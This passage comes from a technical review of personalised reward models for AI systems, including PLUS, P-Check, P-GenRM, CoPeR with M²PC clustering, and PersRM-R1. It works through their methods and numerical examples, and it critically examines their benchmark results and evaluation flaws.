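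| User's actual preferences given as text | 100 | 69.1 | 70.6 | 62.6 |

The abstract gives the gain over the pooled model as 11–77%. These are relative improvements, and the 77% doesn't match the Pets results, where accuracy more than doubled.

Pets is too easy to show differences between the personalised methods. PLUS succeeded most clearly on UF-P-2, where its summaries worked as well as a sentence stating the user's real preference. Even that sentence gave only 69.1% accuracy, so most of the remaining errors must come from the reward model failing to recognise, for example, which response is more honest. On UF-P-4, PLUS scored 8.5 points lower than the reward model did when given the true preferences.

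Compared with Poddar and colleagues' own tests, VPL did far worse on UF-P-2 here and the pooled model did better, so the two sets of tests weren't identical. Nam and colleagues suggest that a fixed-length vector loses too much information when the test conversations are about new subjects.

On PRISM, where the users are real, PLUS beat the ordinary pooled model by 3.1 points. The pooled model that also predicts variation gained 2.0 points without using any information about the user, so at most a small part of the improvement clearly comes from personalisation. The PRISM figure in the last row uses participants' own ratings of how much they valued qualities such as factuality and creativity. These ratings predicted their choices no better than the summaries did.

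Training the summariser made the most difference on UF-P-2. A 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on summaries from the much larger GPT-4o reached 59.3% accuracy. A 3-billion-parameter summariser trained together with an even smaller reward model reached 69.4%. On UF-P-4, the same two set-ups differed by only about one percentage point.

For one user in Pets, the untrained summariser wrote that the user liked short, factual information, which didn't help in choosing between cats and dogs. After training, it wrote that the user wanted to read about cats. PLUS also needs less from users than VPL does. When Nam and colleagues gave the summariser only the responses that users had chosen, accuracy on UF-P-2 fell by about one point, to 68.3%. This matters because most people who use an AI system see one answer at a time and never reject anything.

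Other models can use the summaries without further training. Summaries of known PRISM users raised GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from 65.7% to 77.3% in conversations about values and from 52.2% to 73.0% in controversial ones. GPT-4.1, which was more accurate without summaries (75.5% and 69.1%), gained only about three points in each.

PLUS rewards a summary for being useful to the reward model, but its training does not check whether the summary is true. Some of the PRISM summaries are also vague. One describes preferences that "lean towards a balanced response between detail and brevity", which gives a reward model little basis for choosing between a longer and a shorter answer.

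### P-Check: new criteria for each question

Seo and Lee (2026) argue in *P-CHECK* that a judge should be given a checklist written for each question rather than a description of the user, because what matters to the same person changes with the request. The system writes the checklist before it looks at any response. For someone choosing between two phones, the criteria might be to compare named features, avoid subjective advice and use concise bullet points.

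A preliminary experiment with 100 users from PersonalRewardBench supports the argument. Seo and Lee gave four language models a user's history and a question, and asked which of two checklists explained the user's choice. The models were right 50–53% of the time, which is close to chance, so they could hardly infer the user's criteria. When given a correct checklist, built from the same user's other choices on the same question, the models picked the preferred response 81–87% of the time, compared with 66–69% when given a correct persona. A real system would have to write the checklist without knowing those other choices, so the result shows only how much a good checklist could help.

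P-Check trains a 3-billion-parameter model to write checklists. To make training examples, GPT-4o-mini first summarises a user's history. Given this summary, a question, and the chosen and rejected responses, it then lists criteria that only the chosen response meets.

Many of these criteria would be trivial, or would reflect general quality that everyone wants. P-Check therefore weights them. It finds three users whose tastes are far from this user's and has a language model write the answer that each of them would like. These three answers join the rejected response in a pool of negatives. A language model scores every response from 1 to 10 on each criterion. Let P be the chosen response's total score and N the average total of the negatives. The saliency of a criterion c is the rise in N/P when c is left out:

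saliency(c) = N₋c / P₋c − N / P

Suppose the chosen phone comparison scores 9 for comparing named features, 8 for avoiding subjective advice and 8 for using bullet points, and the negatives average 3, 4 and 8. The totals are 25 and 15, so N/P is 0.60. Without the first criterion, the ratio rises to 12/16 = 0.75, so that criterion's saliency is 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15. Without the second, it is 11/17 = 0.65, which gives a saliency of about 0.05. Without the third, it falls to 7/17 = 0.41, so the saliency of bullet points is negative, because the negatives also average 8 on them. P-Check sets negative values to zero. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are about 0.76, 0.24 and 0.

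The checklist writer learns these weights as three labels: essential, important and optional. Given only a new question and the user's summary, it writes the criteria, with a label and evidence for each. A judge scores each response on every criterion, and the weighted sum of these scores is the reward.

Seo and Lee trained P-Check on PRISM users and tested it on other people from PersonalRewardBench and BESPOKE, a benchmark of personalised answers based on web search. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, P-Check raised accuracy from 52.8% to 65.1% on PRISM, from 53.6% to 61.6% on Chatbot Arena and from 55.5% to 75.5% on BESPOKE. SynthesizeMe reached 55.2%, 58.8% and 54.7% with the same judge. P-Check's gain averaged about ten points across these tests and three more with a smaller judge, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 19.61%. It also raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 5.9 points on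 PRISM and 9.3 on Chatbot Arena.

The checklist format contributes to P-Check's results. Another baseline used the same information about the user but learned to write a free-form explanation of the preferred choice instead of a checklist. It averaged 55.8% across the six tests, compared with 63.4% for P-Check. The weights also help. Without saliency scoring, P-Check fell from 65.1% to 60.0% on PRISM and from 75.5% to 66.7% on BESPOKE.

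Seo and Lee's comparison doesn't include a plain pooled reward model. In the SynthesizeMe experiments, a pooled model with 8 billion parameters reached 64.3% on PRISM, less than a point below P-Check, and 68.3% on Chatbot Arena, well above P-Check. The pooled model had the advantage of training on data from both sources and on earlier choices by the test users, whereas P-Check had trained only on other PRISM users. Still, P-Check's large gains are over untrained judges, and there is little evidence that it beats a pooled model when pooled data are plentiful.

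Seo and Lee point out that tone and pacing are hard to put into explicit checklist criteria, and that a mistaken criterion directly affects the score.

### Personas, rubrics and reasoning chains

A persona describes the user, a rubric lists the criteria for judging responses to one request, and a reasoning chain connects the evidence to a score. They are easy to confuse because all three are text about preferences, and one model may write them together.

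Suppose a user wants brevity while driving and detail at a desk, and asks about the parking rules on a street. Response A is two sentences long, and Response B is a full page with every exemption. On a scale of 1 to 10, A gets 9 for brevity and 3 for completeness, and B gets 2 for brevity and 9 for completeness.

An accurate persona would be "wants short answers while driving and full ones at a desk". This persona is the same in both places, so it can't settle by itself which response is better, and the rubric has to change with the situation. In the car, the rubric might put 80% of the weight on brevity and 20% on completeness, so A scores 7.8 and B scores 3.4. At the desk the weights swap, and A scores 4.2 and B scores 7.6. A persona that averages over situations, such as "likes a balance of detail and brevity", suggests equal weights. A then scores higher in both places, 6.0 to 5.5, which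 is wrong at the desk.

The reasoning chain explains why the car rubric applies. It might include the facts that the question came by voice from a moving car, that this user has picked the shorter answer on four of five earlier drives, and that answer A takes ten seconds to hear. Neither the persona nor the rubric contains that argument. If the system has no sign that the user is driving, the chain has no basis for applying the car rubric, however good the persona is.

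The persona, the rubric and the chain can each be wrong while the others are right. The persona is out of date if the user has started to prefer short answers at the desk as well, and the user can fix it by editing a sentence. If the persona is right but the system applies the desk weights in the car, the rubric is wrong. The chain is wrong if it cites a choice the user never made, even when the final score is correct.

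PLUS produces only a persona. Its reward model outputs a number, so a user can read the persona but can't see how it affected the score. P-Check writes a rubric and gives evidence for each criterion, but its checklist writer receives only the summary and the question, so the rubric could cover the car only if one of them mentioned it. SynthesizeMe gives its judge a persona and examples, and the judge reasons in writing without a weighted rubric. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines all three approaches: its reward model works out the persona and the scoring criteria within its reasoning chain.

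## Reasoning chains for predicting user satisfaction

In the parking example, the reasoning chain led from the user's situation to a choice between two answers. Fu and colleagues instead use chains to estimate how satisfied a user is. *Modeling User Satisfaction Dynamics in Dialogue via Hawkes Process* (Ye, Hu and Yilmaz, 2023) explains that dialogue systems are hard to evaluate automatically, and that a model that predicts satisfaction can stand in for the users.

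Fu and colleagues first train a model to write a reasoning chain before each rating. They then sort users into two groups, train a separate model on each group, and use both models to guide a final stage of reinforcement learning.

### The conversations and their ratings

The data come from ESConv (Emotional Support Conversation), a dataset of text chats between pairs of crowdworkers, introduced in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021). In each chat, a seeker describes a personal problem, such as a breakup or a lost job, and a supporter tries to help. The supporter labels each of their own messages with a strategy, such as asking a question or making a suggestion. Supporters first had to pass a training tutorial, which only 425 of 5,449 applicants did. After every two messages from the supporter, the seeker gives a star rating for how helpful those messages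 were.

The supporters in ESConv were peers, not professional counsellors. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) points out that they often talk about themselves, which professional norms discourage, so ESConv's ratings may be a poor guide to what works in counselling.

Most ratings are high, with 50.6% at five stars and 29.9% at four in the first release of 1,053 conversations. Liu and colleagues wanted examples of effective support, so they filtered the conversations partly on the seekers' own assessments, including whether their distress had eased. About a fifth of the otherwise usable conversations failed this filter, so many of the least satisfied seekers are probably missing. Ratings also rose during a conversation, from an average of 4.03 in the first of three phases to 4.44 in the last. A model can therefore predict ratings slightly better than chance from how long the chat has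 lasted, without knowing anything about the seeker.

Fu and colleagues use a larger release of 1,300 conversations, with 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They count four or five stars as high satisfaction and anything less as low. In the first release, 79% of the low ratings were three stars, which the scale describes as average, so a low rating usually doesn't mean strong dissatisfaction.

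### Four steps to a rating

Fu and colleagues call their chains CoPeR, for Chain-of-Personalized-Reasoning. Each chain has four steps, of one sentence each:

1. What the seeker wants, judging from the latest message and the conversation so far.
2. Which strategy the supporter mainly used.
3. Whether that strategy matched what the seeker wanted.
4. Why the seeker gave this rating.

The seekers in ESConv never explained their ratings, so GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, writes the reasoning chains for training. It receives the conversation, the type of problem, the seeker's main emotion and the true rating, and is prompted to reconstruct the reasoning behind that rating.

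In one example, a seeker described drinking before bed, sleeping badly and feeling tired at work. The supporter asked whether they had lost their job because of this, and got two stars. GPT-4.1-mini explained that the question was too narrow and may have felt dismissive. Another seeker expected their night to get worse. The supporter asked whether they meant emotional upset and whether they feared for their physical safety, and got five stars. GPT-4.1-mini explained that these questions were caring and relevant. But both supporters had asked about something the seeker had just mentioned, and without the ratings it would be easy to praise the first question and criticise the second. Showing GPT-4.1-mini the rating ensures that it explains the right outcome, but its explanation may still be wrong. Even the strategy it attributed to the supporter matched the recorded label in only 63% of the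 training chains. Fu and colleagues suggest collecting some explanations from the seekers themselves.

The next step is to fine-tune a smaller model, such as Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, on these chains. It sees the conversation but not the rating, and learns to write the chain and then the score. Training minimises

−Σ ln P(aₜ | conversation, a₁ … aₜ₋₁) − ln P(s | conversation, whole chain)

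Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the tokens of the chain and s is the score. The second term is fairly easy to reduce because, in the examples that Fu and colleagues print, step 4 states the number of stars and the model only has to copy it. The model makes its prediction earlier, when it chooses between phrases such as "matched" and "partially matched".

### What the chains added

When four out of five ratings are high, a model can be right most of the time without ever noticing an unhappy seeker. Fu and colleagues therefore report F1 scores. For low ratings, F1 combines precision P, the share of predicted low ratings that really were low, with recall R, the share of real low ratings that the model found:

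F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The F1 score for high ratings is calculated in the same way. Macro F1 is the simple average of the two scores, while weighted F1 weights each by how common that rating is. The table shows macro F1 on the test conversations. The chain prompt asks for the four steps before the rating, and the plain prompt asks only for the rating.

| | Plain prompt | Chain prompt | Chain prompt, trained on chains |
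|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, no fine-tuning | 0.53 | 0.47 | – |
| Llama-3-8B, no fine-tuning | 0.52 | 0.53 | – |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, no fine-tuning | 0.38 | 0.34 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

In the middle column, the fine-tuned models received the chain prompt but trained on scores alone, so they learned to answer without writing the steps. Written reasoning therefore can't easily explain the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B's rise from 0.53 to 0.56. The prompt's wording, which mentions empathy and relevance, may have helped by itself. Training on the chains then added 0.02 for the larger model and 0.03 for the smaller one.

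The chain prompt made GPT-4.1-mini's predictions worse. Fu and colleagues suggest that it constrains the reasoning of a model that hasn't trained on the task. The separate F1 scores show that the model became harsher. Assuming that 81% of the test ratings were high, the model wrongly labelled about 47% of those high ratings as low with the plain prompt and about 59% with the chain prompt. Asking the model whether the support matched the seeker's wishes may have made it more critical.

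Fu and colleagues don't compare their models with a rule that always answers "high", but their counts of ratings by supporter strategy let us calculate its score. Of 6,506 ratings, 5,302 were high, or 81.5%. For high ratings, the rule has a precision of 0.815 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.90. Its F1 for low ratings is 0. Its weighted F1 is therefore 0.815 × 0.90, or about 0.73. Llama-3-8B scored higher than this when trained on chains (0.76) but lower when fine-tuned with the plain prompt (0.71).

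The share of high ratings in the test conversations may differ from that in the whole dataset, but it is probably close, because the reported weighted scores are consistent with a share of about 81%.

The models look better on macro F1. Always answering "high" scores 0.45, and guessing at random with the right proportion of highs and lows scores 0.50, so 0.58 is a real but small improvement.

Of every 100 ratings, about 18 are low and 82 are high. The F1 scores imply that the model trained on chains correctly predicts about 5 of the low ratings and 72 of the high ones, 77 in total. The rule gets 82 right but never finds an unhappy seeker. Anyone who mainly wants to find unhappy seekers might prefer GPT-4.1-mini with the plain prompt, which found about three quarters of the low ratings but also raised many false alarms. Its F1 for low ratings was 0.40, the highest on the test set, compared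 with 0.30 for the model trained on chains.

Small differences between these models are weak evidence that one is better than another. The test set probably has about 770 ratings, of which some 140 are low, so the gain from training Llama-3-8B on chains, from 0.56 to 0.58, would come from recognising about five more low ratings. Fu and colleagues used a single random seed, so they did not directly measure how much the results would vary with retraining.

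### Sorting users into a majority and a minority

Fu and colleagues worry that a model trained on everyone's ratings will learn the habits of the majority. They treat each conversation as one user, and place that user in the majority if more than 60% of the conversation's ratings are high, and in the minority otherwise. This puts 81.4% of conversations in the majority.

By this definition, the minority are the seekers who were less satisfied. They may have had unusual tastes, or they may have had a worse supporter. Fu and colleagues looked for a difference in taste by dividing the supporters' strategies into two kinds. Emotion-oriented strategies include reassurance and reflecting the seeker's feelings, while cognition-oriented ones include questions, information and suggestions. The table shows how often each kind got a high rating.

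| | Emotion-oriented | Cognition-oriented |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 94% | 91% |
| Minority | 44% | 33% |

Both groups preferred emotional support. Fu and colleagues describe the effect as stronger in the minority, where the gap is 11 percentage points, compared with 3 in the majority. But the majority's rate of 91% has little room to rise, so it is fairer to compare odds, the number of high ratings for each low one. The odds of a high rating were 1.5 times as great for emotion-oriented messages in the majority and 1.6 times as great in the minority. The two groups therefore differed greatly in how generously they rated but had almost the same preference between the two kinds of support. Knowing how generously a user rates helps to predict their star ratings, but not which kind of support they would choose.

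A working system doesn't know in advance which group a new user belongs to, because the user hasn't rated anything yet. Fu and colleagues' answer is a clustering method called Majority-Minority Preference-Aware Clustering (M²PC). It starts with two copies of the fine-tuned model, one for each group, and an equal number of training conversations from each. It divides each group's conversations at random into 20 batches, with about ten conversations in a batch. Two steps then alternate:

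1. Each batch moves to whichever copy has the lower perplexity on its text.
2. Each copy trains further on the batches it now has.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average surprise per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln P(token))

If one copy gives every token in a batch a probability of 1/4 and the other gives every token 1/5, their perplexities are 4 and 5, so the batch goes to the first copy. Fu and colleagues call the method unsupervised because the batches can change groups freely, but it needs the ratings to form the initial groups. In their best run, after two rounds, the majority copy had 23 batches and the minority copy had 17.

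Clustering seemed to help a lot. For the Llama-3-8B trained on chains, macro F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.76, and F1 for low ratings rose from 0.24 to 0.60. These scores are somewhat optimistic because they come from the validation set and Fu and colleagues report the best round. Choosing the best round probably didn't matter much, though, since macro F1 ranged from 0.70 to 0.76 across different rounds and numbers of batches.

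A more serious problem is that the group alone reveals much about the rating, because the groups are defined by ratings. Someone who knew each conversation's group could answer "low" for the whole minority and "high" for the whole majority without reading any messages. On the counts for the whole dataset, this rule gets a macro F1 of 0.78 and a weighted F1 of 0.87, compared with 0.76 and 0.86 for the clustered models. The majority copies behaved much like this rule. The one trained with the chain prompt but without chains had an F1 of 0.96 for high ratings and 0.00 for low ones, so it correctly identified none of the low ratings in its group.

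The large gain could therefore come almost entirely from assigning conversations to the right group. It would be surprising if M²PC could do this from the conversation alone, because the fine-tuned model read the same conversations and reached only 0.55, and comparing perplexities would have to reveal much more. It may do so because perplexity covers the whole conversation, including later messages in which seekers show whether the support helped, or because the text contains the ratings.

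Suppose the two copies predict a conversation equally well up to the words "Low satisfaction". The minority copy was trained on many low ratings and might give these words a probability of 70%, while the majority copy gives them 10%. The minority copy then has the lower perplexity, so the conversation goes to the model more likely to answer "low". The rating would have helped choose the model that predicts it, which would inflate the validation results. The method also couldn't work the same way on a new conversation, which has no rating yet.

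Fu and colleagues don't say whether the text used for clustering includes the rating. The diagram in their published paper shows only the conversation and the prompt entering the clustering step. But the equations use the same set of text to measure perplexity and to train the two copies, which would need the ratings in that text to learn to predict them. Until this is settled, the rise to 0.76 is weak evidence that the method can recognise minority users. Fu and colleagues also give no test results for the two copies used as predictors.

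### Reinforcement learning with two reference models

The last stage of training also uses the two copies. The KL penalty in PPO normally uses a single reference model. Fu and colleagues argue that this reference has learned mostly from satisfied users, so the penalty pulls the model back towards the majority. Their version, PAda-PPO, has two references, the majority and minority copies, and uses the one with the lower perplexity for each rated exchange.

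As with RM-R1, a chain earns +1 or −1 depending on whether its final score is correct. With the penalty, the reward at each token is

reward − 0.2 × KL(model ‖ chosen reference)

The model receives a smaller penalty for predicting "low" when an exchange goes to the minority reference. Suppose, considering only the final answer, that the majority copy gives "low" a 5% chance, the minority copy gives it 60%, and the model in training gives it 50%. The model's KL divergence from the majority copy is 0.83, which adds a penalty of 0.17. Its divergence from the minority copy is 0.02, which adds almost no penalty. Even the larger penalty is small compared with the difference of 2 between a right and a wrong score, so good evidence in the conversation can outweigh it.

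The result is a single model, because the references are needed only to compute the penalty. The table shows macro F1 on the test set for Llama-3-8B.

| | Fine-tuning only | With ordinary PPO | With PAda-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Chain prompt | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Chain prompt, trained on chains | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The group-aware version did better than ordinary PPO for the two models that weren't trained on chains, most clearly with the chain prompt, where the F1 for low ratings rose from 0.22 to 0.36. For the model that writes chains, ordinary PPO did better. Fu and colleagues attribute this to errors in GPT-4.1-mini's chains. They argue that if a chain points to one rating and the chosen reference favours another, the KL penalty grows and training becomes less stable. They didn't test this explanation, and a gap of 0.02 on a test set of this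 size could easily be chance.

The best model that writes reasoning chains and the best model that doesn't both scored a macro F1 of 0.61. Chains helped when fine-tuning was the only training, but with reinforcement learning a model could reach the same score without them.

None of these test results comes close to 0.76, so the large gain from clustering hasn't yet appeared on test conversations. The validation result could still be right, because PAda-PPO uses the two copies only to set a penalty, not to make predictions.

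### How personal the predictions are

CoPeR has no separate input for the user, the u in r(x, y, u). Its prompt contains the conversation, the type of problem and the seeker's emotion, all from the current chat. Suppose two seekers have the same problem and type the same words, but one gave five stars throughout an earlier conversation and the other never gave more than three. CoPeR has no record of those earlier conversations, so it can't predict different ratings for them. Fu and colleagues also don't mention giving the model earlier ratings from the same conversation, though these would quickly show how generous a seeker is.

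CoPeR adapts to what someone seems to want at that moment, as with the driver who wants a short answer in the car. If a seeker asks for advice and gets only sympathy, the model can note the mismatch in its reasoning chain. But this doesn't show whether that seeker generally prefers advice to sympathy.

The group models only divide conversations into two kinds, so they don't add a personal record. Fu and colleagues also used the models' internal vectors to look for smaller subgroups within the majority and the minority. For the model trained on chains, the reported numbers of "users" in these subgroups add up to 766, but the validation set has only about 130 conversations, so a "user" here must be a single rated exchange. Weighted F1 was as low as 0.20 in one minority subgroup, but that subgroup had only four exchanges, so its score is weak evidence about any group of people. Fu and colleagues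 acknowledge that the method doesn't model some of these subgroups well.

The same person can also appear more than once, since the first release of ESConv has 1,053 conversations but only 532 seekers. Someone who had a helpful supporter the first time and an unhelpful one the second could count as a majority user and then as a minority user. Fu and colleagues put no conversation in both the training and the test data, but a seeker with two conversations could have one in each. Their test therefore measures how well the models predict ratings in new conversations, which may include people from the training data.

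Linking each seeker's conversations would allow a direct test of personalisation. The model could read a person's first conversation and its ratings before predicting the ratings in the second. Any improvement over reading the second conversation alone would be evidence of what the first conversation and its ratings add. But with an average of two conversations per person, it would be hard to separate a lasting preference from the effect of one good or bad supporter.

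## Reward models that reason from a user's history to a score

CoPeR reasons about a single conversation and knows nothing about the person's earlier ones. P-GenRM, which Zhang and colleagues built at Alibaba, starts from what the user has chosen before. Its input is a new question, two candidate responses and three of the user's past choices, each with the response they preferred and the one they rejected. If the user has said how they want an AI system to behave, that can go in too. The model then writes one long text, which contains:

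1. a persona, limited to what matters for the current question
2. a list of criteria, with percentage weights that add up to 100
3. a score from 1 to 10 for each response on each criterion
4. a weighted total for each response.

The response with the higher total is the predicted choice. SynthesizeMe writes a persona once and uses it for every question, whereas P-GenRM writes a new persona and new criteria for each one. In the parking example, P-GenRM could therefore score short answers higher when the user is in the car and complete answers higher when the user is at the desk, if the input shows where the user is.

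### How the weights decide the verdict

Suppose a user asks whether to repair an old car or replace it. Their past choices suggest that they care about practical detail, balance and tone, and the model gives these weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Response A explains how to get the repair done but barely mentions replacement, so it scores 8, 4 and 6. Response B compares the two options fairly but says less about what to do next, so it scores 5, 9 and 7. The totals are:

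A: 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.4

B: 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 7 = 6.6

B wins narrowly. If the model interpreted the same history slightly differently and set the weights at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, A would win by 6.8 to 6.2, even though the responses and their scores on the criteria would be the same.

If tone keeps its weight of 0.2, the verdict changes once the weight on practical detail passes 0.525, which is 0.025 above the first estimate. Three past choices can't determine a weight that precisely. Each choice shows only which response the user liked more, so it gives one inequality that the weights should satisfy, and many sets of weights will satisfy all three.

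One remedy is to write several chains and average their totals. Suppose three chains give practical detail weights of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.6. B leads by 0.6 in the first and 0.2 in the second, and A leads by 0.6 in the third. On average B leads by 0.07, so the one chain that disagrees doesn't decide the result. Zhang and colleagues found that averaging 32 chains raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.6% on Chatbot Arena and from 65.3% to 67.7% on PRISM. Random variation between chains therefore explains only a small part of the model's errors. The extra chains add less time than their number suggests, because the model reads the long prompt once and writes the chains in parallel.

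Zhang and colleagues publish two of the model's analyses for the same user. When the user asked for music recommendations, the weights were 30 for helpfulness, 20 for factual accuracy, 15 for fluency, 10 each for creativity, diversity and values, and 5 for safety. When the user asked whether people are responsible for their immoral actions, helpfulness stayed at 30, but creativity and diversity were dropped and philosophical engagement was added at 15. The second analysis also contains a slip that a reader can spot and object to. It lists the user's weight on values as 30 when the topic is ethical, but then gives values and tone a weight of 5.

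P-GenRM sets the weights with both responses in its input. When a shift of 2.5 points can change the winner, a model already biased towards one response could easily produce weights that favour it. P-Check, by contrast, writes its checklist before it receives any response.

### P-GenRM's three stages of training

In the first stage, the reward model learns to imitate chains of the kind described above, written by OpenAI's reasoning model o3. For each chain, o3 receives a user's past choices and stated wishes, a new question and two responses. The prompt doesn't include which response the user preferred, so o3 has to predict the choice. Rejection sampling then discards the failed chains, presumably those that give the higher total to the response the user rejected. Zhang and colleagues fine-tune Llama 3.1, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, on the remaining chains.

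The filter checks whether the choice is right, not whether the persona is accurate. With this prompt, o3 picked the preferred response 63.9% of the time on the PRISM test pairs. If o3 either worked out the answer or guessed at random, it would have worked out about 28% of pairs and guessed another 36% correctly, so more than half of the chains that pass the filter would have reached the right choice by luck. The training pairs may be easier than the test pairs, and real reasoning doesn't divide so clearly into these two cases, but many of the chains that Llama learns to copy probably contain mistaken accounts of the user.

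In the second stage, the model receives the past choices without the stated wishes, so it has to infer the wishes before writing its chain as before. Stated wishes seem to contain information that is hard to infer from choices. In a preliminary test on 15% of the PRISM data, o3 was 62.4% accurate with no information about the user and 64.0% accurate when it first inferred a persona. It was 64.2% accurate with the user's own instructions to the AI, and 66.2% accurate with the persona, the instructions and the user's ratings of qualities such as factuality and creativity.

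Training in this stage uses GRPO, and each chain earns

R = 0.5 × process reward + 1.0 × outcome reward

The outcome reward is 1 if the preferred response gets the higher total and 0 if it doesn't, and badly formatted output incurs a penalty of 0.1. The process reward is a number from 0 to 1. A language model acting as a judge sets it according to how well the chain covers the user's stated wishes, which P-GenRM can't see. If there are no stated wishes, the judge uses a list that another model call infers from the user's past choices, so it is comparing one guess about the user with another.

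Suppose the model writes four chains for the same question:

| Final choice | Judge's score | Reward | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 1.45 | +0.65 |
| Right | 0.3 | 1.15 | +0.35 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | 0.45 | −0.35 |
| Wrong | 0.3 | 0.15 | −0.65 |

GRPO makes the first two chains more likely and the last two less likely. A well-formatted chain with the right choice always earns at least 1.0 and one with the wrong choice never earns more than 0.5, so the judge's score can't outweigh the user's choice. The judge's score matters most when all the chains make the same choice, because the model can still learn which chains described the user better, whereas it would learn nothing from the outcome reward alone.

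In the third stage, training gradually shifts towards pairs in which the rejected response is hard to tell from the preferred one. Zhang and colleagues drop the process reward in this stage so that the model no longer has to match a list of wishes and can explore more ways of reaching the right choice.

### What each stage added

The table shows pairwise accuracy in per cent for the 8-billion-parameter model on the two parts of PersonalRewardBench. The standard errors are 1.4 to 2.2 points on Chatbot Arena and 0.5 to 0.9 on PRISM.

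| | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| No training, ordinary prompt | 56.4 | 52.0 |
| No training, prompt that asks for the chain | 62.2 | 58.3 |
| Imitation of o3's chains | 66.8 | 57.1 |
| Imitation, then GRPO with the process reward only | 69.1 | 60.9 |
| Imitation, then GRPO with the outcome reward only | 70.2 | 62.7 |
| Imitation, then GRPO with both rewards | 71.1 | 63.8 |
| All three stages | 72.7 | 65.3 |

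Zhang and colleagues' ablation may overstate the benefit of imitating o3, because it starts from the ordinary prompt. With the prompt that asks for a chain, the untrained model did as well on PRISM as the model trained on o3's chains, so there is no clear sign that imitation improved the judgements there. The comparison isn't quite fair, because that prompt also has a place for the user's stated wishes, which the trained model is meant to do without. Most of the gain on PRISM came from the two later stages, which added 8.2 points there and 5.9 on Chatbot Arena.

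Imitation alone also left the model less accurate than its teacher, o3, which scored 69.1% on Chatbot Arena and 63.9% on PRISM with the chain prompt. The fully trained P-GenRM scored slightly higher than o3 on both, and also outperformed a pooled reward model of the same size, which scored 67.2% and 63.3%. A small model that learns only from another model's text will probably inherit that model's limits, but reinforcement learning also uses the user's actual choices, including ones that o3 would have predicted wrongly.

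According to Zhang and colleagues, both rewards are necessary. The evidence for the outcome reward is reasonably good on PRISM, where leaving it out lowered the score by 2.9 points. Leaving out the process reward lowered the score by only 0.9 points on Chatbot Arena and 1.1 on PRISM, which is close to the margin of error. Still, training with the process reward alone improved the model's choices on PRISM by 3.9 points, even though the model was rewarded only for covering the user's wishes and not for choosing correctly.

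The third stage added about 1.5 points on each dataset. Zhang and colleagues don't compare this stage with equal further training on ordinary pairs, so the gain may have come from the extra training rather than the harder pairs. Making the model larger helped little, with the 70-billion-parameter version reaching 73.4% and 66.2%.

The number of past choices mattered more. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose from 59.8% with one past choice to 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three, then was 72.5% with four. Zhang and colleagues argue that three is the fewest that can show whether a preference is consistent. That might explain some improvement at three, but it is odd that the third choice added eight points and the fourth added none.

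It is harder to say how much P-GenRM gains from rewriting the persona for every question. When Zhang and colleagues gave o3 both kinds of prompt, the chain prompt beat SynthesizeMe's fixed one by 1.4 points on Chatbot Arena and 5.4 on PRISM. But PRISM participants had written down what they wanted, and the chain prompt has a place for this information. The larger gain on PRISM may therefore come from those stated preferences rather than from adapting the persona to each question. With Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, the chain prompt's advantage was 1.7 points on both datasets.

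### PersRM-R1: judging from a sample of writing

*PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a single piece of the user's writing, such as an email or essay, as the user history, so the user doesn't need to have compared AI responses before. The reward model takes this sample, a topic and two candidate texts. It lists criteria such as tone and fluency, analyses both texts, and scores each on how well it matches the user's style.

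The samples come from CCAT, a collection of news articles by 50 authors, and CMCC, which has emails, essays and other writing by 21 people. None of these authors chose between responses, so Li and colleagues construct the preferences. For each sample they produce matching texts, which should get a high score, and non-matching texts, which should get a low one. They also had GPT-4o rate how similar 300 texts of each kind were to the author's writing, on a scale from 0 to 10:

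| Candidate text | Intended label | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Another text by the same author | Match | 9.41 |
| A text by the author with a few words replaced by synonyms | Match | 9.39 |
| A language model's imitation of the author | Non-match | 5.89 |
| A text by a different author | Non-match | 3.86 |
| A language model's text in a random style | Non-match | 2.41 |

Even the imitations, which are supposed to be the difficult cases, are 3.5 points below the matches. The random texts come from a prompt for something unpredictable and perhaps absurd, so they should be easy to distinguish from a news report. The matches are also human writing, apart from the replaced words, while a language model wrote two of the three kinds of non-match. A reward model could therefore get many pairs right by recognising machine-written text, without learning anything about the author.

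To get reasoning chains for their models to imitate, the researchers gave about 17,200 pairs to the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. It wrote criteria, an analysis and two scores for each pair, and they kept the chains in which the matching text scored higher. This filter, which they describe as selecting "faithful" reasoning, only checks that the scores agree with the label, so a chain can pass even if its stated reasons had nothing to do with the score.

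The model is fine-tuned on these chains, then trained with GRPO. A chain gets a reward of +1 if the matching text scores higher, 0 if it doesn't, and −1 if the program can't read the output.

Li and colleagues tested each part of this training on Qwen2.5-7B. The last column gives results on kinds of writing that were absent from training, such as blogs and chat logs.

| | CCAT | CMCC | New kinds of writing |
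|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 77.6 | 75.8 | 72.4 |
| Imitation only | 86.1 | 87.7 | 82.2 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 83.7 | 84.2 | 80.2 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 93.8 | 94.6 | 92.3 |

On CCAT, imitation alone added 8.5 points, reinforcement learning alone added 6.1, and the two together added 16.2, so the effects are roughly additive. A model that started reinforcement learning without fine-tuning wrote shorter reasoning chains and received less reward. GRPO can only strengthen chains that the model already writes some of the time, and imitation makes the model write good ones more often before GRPO begins.

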